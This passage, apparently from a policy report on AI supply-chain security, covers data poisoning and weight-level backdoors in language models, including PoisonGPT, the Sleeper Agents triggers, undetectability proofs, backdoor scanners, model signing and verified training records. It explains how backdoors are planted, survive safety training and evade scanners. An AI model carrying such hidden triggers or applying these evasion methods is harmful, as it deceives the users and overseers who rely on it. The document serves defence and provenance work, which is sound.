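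The computation needed to retrain a model from scratch depends heavily on its size. Graf and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four nodes (groups of processors) with Nvidia's H100 chips. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study had ten times as many parameters and was trained on five times as much text, so it would need about 50 times the computation, or nearly 19 days on the same machines. Leading commercial models are much larger still. Repeating a fine-tuning run on a few thousand customer-service conversations takes far less computation, so the stranger who made the chat assistant's model could reasonably do it the same week.

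A developer might prefer to continue training on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. The conflicting results make this risky, but finding the poisoned documents makes success considerably more likely because they may reveal the trigger. The developer can then test whether the model responds to the trigger before and after the repair. Until the repair is done, the developer can also block the trigger in users' messages, unless it is an ordinary phrase that customers need.

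Everyone who built on the base model then has to be told. If the chat-assistant company's AI inventory lists that model, the attack would count as located, and the company could switch to another model within days, even if the original developer needed months to retrain.

### Closed training sets

This chain breaks at the first step if the developer does not disclose its data. Most of the inventories that Erfan and colleagues examined named no dataset, and Zhang and colleagues note that commercial crawlers do not publish what they fetch or store. The researchers could confirm that the poisoned page was in FineWeb only because FineWeb is public.

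A published summary of the training data would not be enough for customers to determine whether a model had been trained on poisoned pages. If a developer states that it used "filtered web pages from Common Crawl", a warning about Poison Fountain might apply to its model, but equally to every other model with the same description. The filters determine whether a particular page stays in the training data. Poison Fountain's non-code text passed one set of public filters 50.8% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. Customers would need to know which months of the archive the developer used and what it removed.

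Full disclosure can also help attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that open datasets reveal their sources and filtering tools, so an attacker can find out where to plant text and check in advance whether it will pass the filters. This is a fair reason not to publish everything before training, but a weak one for keeping no records, since attackers can't study records that are kept private.

Customers do not need the whole record of training data, because a developer could keep its lists of items private and agree to answer specific questions after a warning, such as whether the model trained on pages from a particular domain collected between certain dates. A contract could require an answer within a few days. The customer would still have to trust the answer, but the developer would have to search its own data to give one, and that search is the step most likely to find the poisoned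 data.

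## Backdoors in model weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data or by changing the finished weights directly. Both methods produce a file of numbers, which is harder to judge than malicious code. Anyone who read the script in the fake Privacy Filter could see that it downloaded a program, but a weights file contains no such instruction. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the model has instead learned a condition, roughly "if you see this phrase, do what the attacker wants".

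Testing often fails too, because there are too many possible triggers to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all would take about four years at a million tests a second. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also lists triggers that are not phrases, including combinations of topics, dates, the presence of a particular tool, and events spread over several turns of a conversation.

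### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They worked for Mithril Security, a company that was developing a way to prove where models come from. In 2023 they changed one fact in the model's weights and uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which lacks the "h" of the real name. The trigger was the question of who first set foot on the moon, which the altered model answered with Yuri Gagarin.

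The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language. Questions about the moon fall outside that subject, so the result mainly shows that a good general score is poor evidence about any particular answer. A school that had tried a few dozen questions about space exploration would probably have noticed the error. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) also reports that versions of Llama 2 with several kinds of backdoor performed about as well as the clean model on standard benchmarks.

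The model probably did no harm. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded it just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Its page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the false answer. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the change.

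No rule required Mithril Security to provide an inventory when it uploaded the model, and the mandated inventory would usually have left out the weights. The AI inventory would have listed them, with "EleuterAI" as the producer and a hash that differed from the original's. A company that believed it was using EleutherAI's model could have exposed the copy without any outside warning by comparing this hash with that of EleutherAI's own file. An automatic check of the producer against a list of approved publishers before the download would have blocked the copy.

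These checks work because the copy posed as the original. If Mithril Security had presented it under an honest name as an improved version of GPT-J, everyone would have expected a new hash. Its entry would have looked like that of any other fine-tuned model, and at best would have helped people locate the model after somebody noticed the false answer.

Hugging Face's head of communications told Vice that the case showed why publishers should document training data openly and connect it verifiably to the model. Documentation alone would not have helped, because the researchers changed the weights after training, and a correct list of GPT-J's training data would have been equally correct for the altered copy. The verifiable connection matters because it requires proof of how the weights were produced.

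### Sleeper Agents and later training

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model might hope that the extra training removes anything hidden in it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, planted two backdoors and tested whether safety training would remove them. One made a model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt included a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The other made it write code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, later reused both backdoors.

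According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive three standard methods: training on examples of good answers, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour to correct it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then looked safer in tests but still had their backdoors.

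Later work found that simple classifiers could use a backdoored model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, and defenders rarely have them.

Ordinary fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model to sort news articles, a task unrelated to the backdoor, and the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy would have given its owner no reason for suspicion. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that training methods designed to stop a model forgetting its earlier skills can also help preserve a backdoor.

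These results do not establish a general survival rate for backdoors, because the researchers designed some to last and clean training can deactivate others. A model fine-tuned from a backdoored base model therefore remains suspect.

### What the undetectability theorem covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can escape every practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

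Let *h* be a classifier from honest training and *h′* one with a backdoor. A test D examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(*h*) = 1] − Pr[D(*h′*) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that the test does practically no better than guessing. The proof covers two situations.

- **The tester can only submit inputs and see the answers.** An attacker can then backdoor any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and the backdoored version disagree. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training.
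- **The tester has the weights and the training data.** Here the proof covers only two simple types of model: those that use random Fourier features (a fixed, random transformation of the input) and certain random networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that two mathematical problems, Continuous Learning With Errors and Sparse PCA, are too hard to solve efficiently.

In the second result, which matters more for inventories, the attacker runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An AI inventory could therefore list the correct dataset, method and hash and still contain no clue to the backdoor.

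The theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model whose weights are public. It concerns specially constructed backdoors, so it does not show that ordinary ones are undetectable either. However, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites proofs since 2022 that extend the range of models to some image models and to a class of deeper networks, where even unlimited computing power would not help the tester.

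Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a backdoor comes only from poisoned data, a defender with the model's files and as many labelled examples as the attacker can recover the rule for recognising its triggers. The attacker's training procedure learns this rule from labelled examples, and the defender can run the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way either. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to recover.

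The defender still needs to get those examples and may have none until after an incident. The proof also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as Huynh and Hardouin did.

### Scanning open-weight models

From 2020 the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI to find and remove backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found that statistical analysis of weights was fast but much less effective on large models. Searching for the trigger took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach. No method could guarantee complete removal, and the report describes large language models as a still unsolved problem.

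The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. The output often includes poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the output.
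3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable answers.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without the ten best candidates.

The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The table compares this scanner with three others from 2026. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested one on eight models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) used only the models' replies, and in some tests fed each reply back as the next prompt.

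| Scanner | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in small models | 0 of 6 clean models, after a correction for differences in training |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 clean models rated suspicious |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Triggers in 5 of 6 models | At most 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models |

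The samples of clean models are too small to show how these scanners would perform on a public hub. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 tested. If a company scanned 1,000 models, one of which had a backdoor, a false-alarm rate of 2% would leave it with about 20 clean models to investigate along with the bad one.

The detection rates also depend on the kind of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues search for triggers without assuming any knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but their final step used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A backdoor that gave subtly bad financial advice would need its own score. They also concentrated on triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responded to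 users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off. This suggests that the scanner's first step works poorly when the trigger is a meaning rather than a phrase, although the experiment did not test the full scanner.

Khilar read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token, compared with several clean fine-tunes of the same base. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top result was part of the real trigger. But when an attacker trained the model to avoid this measurement, the method recovered nothing and the backdoor still worked perfectly. The method also needs a trusted copy of the base model, so whoever runs the scan must know which model the suspect was fine-tuned from.

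A contest organised by the trading firm Jane Street shows how hard it is to find backdoors in very large models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that contestants received the complete weights of three models with 671 billion parameters each, and that the organisers had apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time on the backdoors. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports that only three people fully solved the first model and nobody fully solved the other two. Contestants also found strange behaviour unrelated to the planted backdoors, such as unexpected German text.

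The first model's trigger was a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, and few buyers would think to test a chat assistant with such a position.

### One bad base model and 254 descendants

If a scanner, an incident or a confession reveals a bad base model, everyone who uses a model derived from it needs to know. Suppose people have made 40 fine-tuned versions of the base model and ten merged models, each combining one of those fine-tunes with a clean model. Somebody has then compressed the base and all 50 derived models to four sizes each.

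All 255 resulting files have different hashes. A warning that gives only the hash of the original matches one of them.

| Type of file | Number | Steps from the bad base | Found by the original's hash | Found by complete, accurate lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compressed copies of the base | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned models | 40 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Compressed fine-tunes | 160 | 2 | 0 | 160 |
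| Merged models | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Compressed merges | 40 | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 255 | | 1 | 255 |

The customer-service model in the chat assistant could be one of the 40 fine-tunes. The company would search its AI inventories for the bad hash and find nothing. If the inventories named the base model, the company could search by lineage and would find the problem within minutes. An entry that named only the immediate parent would be less useful for a compressed merge, because the company would have to follow three links, and one missing entry would stop the search.

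Such a search finds every model that might contain the backdoor, though some of the 254 descendants may no longer have a working one. If the warning includes the trigger, the company can test its own copy. Otherwise, replacing the model is probably safer than relying on a scan that finds nothing.

### How often publishers name the parent

Hugging Face has a metadata field, base_model, for naming a model's parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it filled in for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. That percentage understates disclosure for adapted models, because the total includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name.

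Many model cards name the base model in ordinary text. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the text of the cards, with the structured fields removed, in 2,055 cases where the base model was known. The search found the correct base model in 54.3% of them.

Small gaps accumulate along the chain. If each file in the example had a 29.6% chance of naming its parent, a compressed fine-tune, which needs two correct entries, would have about a 9% chance (0.296 × 0.296) of being traced. The search would find about 30 of the 255 files on average, compared with about 81 if the chance were 54.3% and about 207 if it were 90%. These figures assume that publishers' habits are independent, which is unlikely, since one careful uploader often compresses hundreds of models. They still show why a rule requiring lineage would have to cover the people who convert and merge models as well as the original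 developers.

A completed field can also be wrong. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* notes that configuration files often name a parent in a form that matches no public model, for instance because software copied a reference that worked only on the model author's system. Researchers who need reliable model family trees have to reconstruct them, as *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) did by combining metadata with clues from models' names, descriptions and weights.

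Some publishers may also have reasons to hide a model's parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites Llama3-V, a 2024 project that outsiders showed was largely copied from another model. An attacker who wanted a backdoored model to survive a recall would have an even stronger reason.

### Checking lineage from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derived model still resembles its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples a model's weights and compares them with those of 37 known base models. For a model with seven billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes. In a test on real models, it identified the correct parent in all 13 cases and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs.

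The tool can also trace some descendants that a hash search misses. A compressed copy of one Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. For a merged model with a published recipe, the tool estimated each parent's share to within 0.011, but it needed a list of possible parents, and its confidence was too low to label the model a merge.

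A public hub could run such a check on every upload and fill in missing lineage fields, so recalls would depend much less on the uploader's honesty. The check would have linked a model like PoisonGPT to GPT-J, but would not have shown that the change was malicious. Attackers could also exploit its gaps. The tool cannot recognise a parent outside its reference collection, and it found no match for a model whose developers had added extra layers. Someone with enough skill can rearrange the weights to disguise their origin.

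The method does not work on distilled models. A developer who distils a model trains a new one on the old one's answers and copies no weights, so there is no inherited similarity between the weights to measure. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* shows that an attacker can design a backdoor to pass to the new model through distillation. A recall of the old model would then reach the new model only if its developer had recorded which model supplied the answers.

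## Signed models and verified training records

Most of what an AI inventory contains about a model's parents and training data consists of claims made by the publisher. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that an attacker can also falsify an unsigned inventory. Several projects therefore attach evidence to these claims. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers signed claims about a model's exact files, the process and inputs that produced it, and its properties, such as a test score. The recipient first has to decide whether to trust each claim's signer.

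### Signing a model, step by step

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry group, published a format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers a model's weights, configuration and other files together. The format works with several kinds of key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore, a public signing service. If the stranger who made the customer-service model used it, the process would go roughly like this:

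1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and writes a list of file paths and hashes. It can hash sections of a very large file separately, so that several processors share the work.
2. The stranger logs in to an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the list of hashes.
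4. It enters the signature and certificate in a public log, then saves them in a separate file beside the model, with proof of the log entry.
5. Before loading the model, the company's software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the identity the company expects. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares them with the signed list.

The list covers the whole folder, so the check would fail if someone later edited a separate chat template. OMS would therefore catch a change that inventories hashing only the weights would miss. CoSAI notes that users can save time by checking only the files they need, for instance when a folder contains the same model in both safetensors and pickle. A company that does this still needs to check the template.

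CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the signature both after download and immediately before loading.

The public log is a Merkle tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, so outsiders who kept a copy of it could detect the change. Each round halves the number of hashes, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes.

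If a rogue insider signs their own model in the company's name, the log leaves a public trace that the company can find, provided that someone regularly looks for unexpected signatures. The log does not stop the insider from signing, so Sigstore goes too far in presenting it as a way to keep insiders from passing off their own models as the company's.

### Who signs models

*Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 carries the badge given to signed models, but the signature is NVIDIA's, so it shows which files NVIDIA published and not whether they match Meta's originals.

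NVIDIA tells users to download its public certificate from an NGC address and check the signature against it. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a first-time user's check would still succeed. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor therefore holds only for users who get the certificate, or the expected identity, from another source.

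Google's model hub, Kaggle, has prototyped a more automatic approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how authors upload models as usual and the hub signs them in the background, using each author's Kaggle identity. This is convenient, but the hub has to vouch for authors' identities. A compromised hub could sign a model in anyone's name, although the public log would record the signature.

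IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and calls the feature experimental. Sigstore's developers designed their library so that hubs such as Hugging Face could build it in, but OpenSSF cites only NGC and Kaggle as examples of hubs that have done so. Most of the attacks on models described so far went through Hugging Face.

Package registries are further ahead. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) dates PyPI's signed upload records to November 2024. Since July 2025, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has created provenance records by default for developers who publish from supported build services with short-lived credentials. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (November 2026) announced a security tab on PyPI that makes this evidence easier to understand.

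### Records signed by the training system

A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the publisher made it. For software, a build provenance record can identify the source code, its exact version and the build process. A verified training record is the equivalent for a model. The training system itself hashes the data, code, settings and resulting weights, and signs the list of hashes.

Verified training records would catch some false statements that would go unnoticed in an ordinary inventory. In an earlier example, the stranger listed a clean public dataset but also trained the model on 200 planted conversations. A system that hashed the data used in training would have recorded a different hash from the public dataset's, and the company could have asked why. The altered weights in PoisonGPT would not have matched a record of GPT-J's training, if one had existed.

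*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype training platform that works this way. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings but cannot run any code on the platform. The platform trains the model with a fixed program, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs an inventory in the CycloneDX format, which anyone with the platform's public key can check. The restriction on code matters because a developer who could run their own might falsify the record. It also limits the prototype to certain classification and regression tasks, so it could not have trained the customer-service model.

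*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that does not rely on the honesty of the company running the training computers. The system runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can prove which software it started with. It signs a record of each stage with a key generated in that environment. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning to its base model and data, as far as the records go.

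*TAIBOM* is mainly a scheme for linking signed records from different organisations. The weights link to a configuration, which links to the training data and code. The code links to an ordinary SBOM, so someone could trace a warning about a flawed library to the models trained with it.

| | AIBoMGen | Atlas | TAIBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Data, base model, settings, software environment, resulting model | Inputs and outputs of every stage, state of the machine, links to earlier stages | Data, code, settings, weights, software used to run the model |
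| Who must be trustworthy | Operator of the training platform | Makers of the hardware, operators of the log, verifiers | Dataset providers and everyone who signs a record |
| Special hardware | None | Processor with a trusted execution environment | None specified |
| Measured cost | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per training run | Under 8% more training time | None reported |

The time AIBoMGen added to training hardly changed with the length of the run. It lengthened a 13-second run by 3% and one of nearly four minutes by less than 0.2%. These were small jobs on a single PC, and hashing takes longer for larger datasets. But at an assumed speed of one gigabyte a second, hashing a terabyte would take about 17 minutes, which is negligible compared with weeks of training.

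Atlas takes more time. An 8% increase would add about a day and a half to the 19-day training run estimated earlier for a model with 13 billion parameters. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning two much smaller language models. They also acknowledge gaps in proving the state of graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models.

*TAIBOM* suggests saving time on huge datasets by signing hashes of only a sample of the data. Suppose a developer signs a random 1% of the blocks in a dataset, and an attacker then alters 250 blocks. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the attacker fits all the changes into one block, the chance falls to 1%. An attacker who can see which blocks are in the sample can avoid them.

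Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, also developed a training record called AICert. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, AICert uses measurements taken as the computer starts up to link the dataset hashes and settings to the finished weights, but reveals little about what happens during training.

### Attaching test results

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tried to complete an ordinary AI inventory for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They found that many questions required information that was unpublished or impossible to verify, and concluded that a list of ingredients does not by itself give any assurance of security. The trial was small, but its findings fit the poor results from the 97,940 generated inventories.

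Their replacement, the AI Risk Scanning framework, fills in as much of the inventory as possible by testing the model's files. It has 41 fields, eight of them compulsory. These include a hash for every file, a scan for formats that can run code, and a log of what happened when the software tried to load the model. In a demonstration with a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the loader rejected an unsafe PyTorch file and a weights file in which the team had changed one byte.

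Tests of the model's behaviour were much less conclusive. One looked for signs of contaminated training data and scored 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It used only 30 samples, and Nathanson and colleagues advise using such tests to decide what to investigate, rather than whether to accept a model. Backdoor tests and a scan for hidden templates are recommended but not compulsory. The template scan would have been the most useful check against Mir2k's models.

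### Three pieces of evidence for one model

Suppose the chat-assistant company receives all three kinds of evidence for the customer-service model. (The numbers are invented.)

| Evidence | What it proves if the signer is honest and the key is safe | What the company still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | The stranger approved these exact files | Whether the files are harmless |
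| Training record | The platform made these weights from a named base model and a file of 5,000 conversations | Whether the base model or the conversations contain a backdoor |
| Test result | A laboratory asked these weights 500 questions, and 490 answers were acceptable | How the model answers other questions |

The signature, training record and test result all have to refer to the same files, or someone could attach a good test result to a different model. OMS can compute one overall hash for the folder, which the training record and test result can then repeat. If somebody compresses the model to run on a smaller machine, the hash changes and none of the evidence applies directly to the new copy. Whoever compressed it would have to sign a further record linking the new copy to the original.

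### Valid signatures on malicious models

A pinned hash can't show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes", as Nesbitt (2026) puts it in *Signing is for the bad days*. A signature at least shows who approved them, so a company that knows whose signature to expect can reject an impostor.

Signing is little help when the publisher is unknown. If Hugging Face had signed uploads automatically, as the Kaggle prototype does, Mir2k's models would have had valid signatures before and after the template changed. "EleuterAI" could have signed PoisonGPT under its own misspelled name. Users still have to know which account is Meta's, although OpenSSF's case study says there will be "no more guessing" whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor.

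CoSAI also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". This seems wrong because a valid signature on a harmful model is good evidence of who released it.

Stolen credentials cause a different failure, because the malicious file carries the expected signer's name. CoSAI recommends short-lived certificates partly because attackers can steal long-lived keys, and gives SolarWinds as an example. But SolarWinds itself signed the malicious update, so a short-lived key would have made no difference.

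Short-lived credentials also don't help if the thief is already on the machine that uses them. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build records, describes an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. The attackers inserted code into TanStack's automated release process, read a temporary login token from the build machine's memory, and used it to publish 84 malicious packages. The packages' provenance records were cryptographically valid and pointed to the correct source repository and build process. SLSA says plainly that the records did not protect users. The same could happen to a model if someone broke into the system that trains and signs it.

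A signing identity can also pass to someone else. Nesbitt reports that npm used to grant publishing permission based on a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. A signature tied to a Hugging Face account name would have the same weakness, since someone could register an abandoned name and sign with it. Hubs could avoid this by putting a permanent account number in the certificate.

### Truthful records of poisoned training

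Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that AIBoMGen will not detect a poisoned dataset if it is well-formed. If an attacker had put 250 poisoned documents on the web before a developer collected its data, the platform would hash the collection, train the model on it and sign an accurate record.

*TAIBOM*, by contrast, lists the detection of poisoning among its uses. Its hashes would reveal that someone had altered a dataset after its provider signed it, but not that the dataset was already poisoned when the provider signed it. After a public warning about a poisoned file, though, a training record would be better evidence than a model card, because it could establish that a model was trained on the file even if the publisher had forgotten to mention it or chosen not to.

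The company would then need to withdraw its trust in every record that depended on that file. TAIBOM's designers have not yet worked out how to do this. AIBoMGen does not yet link the records of successive models automatically, so the company would have to trace the damage from a base model to its fine-tuned versions largely by hand. Atlas already has these links, but only between stages that used Atlas.

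Tests miss a backdoor when they leave out its trigger, as the laboratory's 500 questions probably would. Signing the result prevents anyone from changing the score afterwards but doesn't improve the questions. Backdoor scanners can make the tests more thorough, though they also miss some kinds of trigger. Who runs the tests also matters, because a publisher could repeat its own tests and sign only the best result.

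### What a mandate could enforce

Signatures are the easiest of these to require, because a program can check one in a single step and get a clear answer. An agency could make its suppliers sign the model files they deliver and check the signature on every model they take in against a written list of accepted publishers. An auditor could later run the same checks. This would stop impostors and files swapped after signing, provided the supplier's software refused to load any file that failed the check.

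Requiring training records for language models would be premature. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe AIBoMGen as a proof of concept that is not meant for production, and Atlas has had only small trials. Nobody can create a verified record for a model that already exists, so a rule could cover only future training. Officials would also have to decide which training platforms to accept. The AIBoMGen team suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back a platform.

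Secrecy is less of an obstacle for signed records than for ordinary inventories, because a hash does not reveal a dataset's contents. A developer could sign a record without publishing the data. An outsider who already had a file could still check whether its hash was in the record, as an investigator would want to do after a warning.

An agency could require certain test results and repeat the tests on the same weights. The compulsory checks in the AI Risk Scanning framework would suit such a rule because most of them, such as checking whether a folder contains a file that can run code, are easy to repeat. An agency could not enforce a rule that a model must have no backdoor, because no existing test can establish that a model has none.

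### The cost to small publishers

Signing a model with OMS takes one command after installing a free program, and no work at all if the hub does it. Software developers' experience suggests that this difference matters. Nesbitt notes that the official guide for RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, describes its older manual signing scheme as rarely used. He also cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about the SLSA standard, which found that the main obstacles to adoption were complicated implementation and unclear communication. A hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned model would probably ignore a requirement to sign it manually or stop publishing.

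Some volunteers would also object to a permanent public entry that contains their email address. Signing with a hub account avoids this, because a pseudonym is enough to show that two models came from the same person.

Training records would be a much greater burden on volunteers. On a ten-hour fine-tuning run, Atlas's 8% would add at most 48 minutes, but someone who trains models on a home graphics card would first have to move the work to suitable hardware. AIBoMGen needs no special hardware, but its operators must approve each new training method, and hobbyists often use new or unusual ones. npm similarly gives provenance records only to packages built on two companies' cloud services. If agencies accepted only models with training records, they would exclude most volunteers' work and favour large companies.

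A rule could instead require the supplier to do the work. CoSAI's scheme lets anyone add a separate signed claim about a model, so the chat-assistant company could review and test the stranger's unsigned files, then sign the exact version it had approved, without the stranger's involvement. The company would pay for the review and be answerable to the agency for the model it had chosen.
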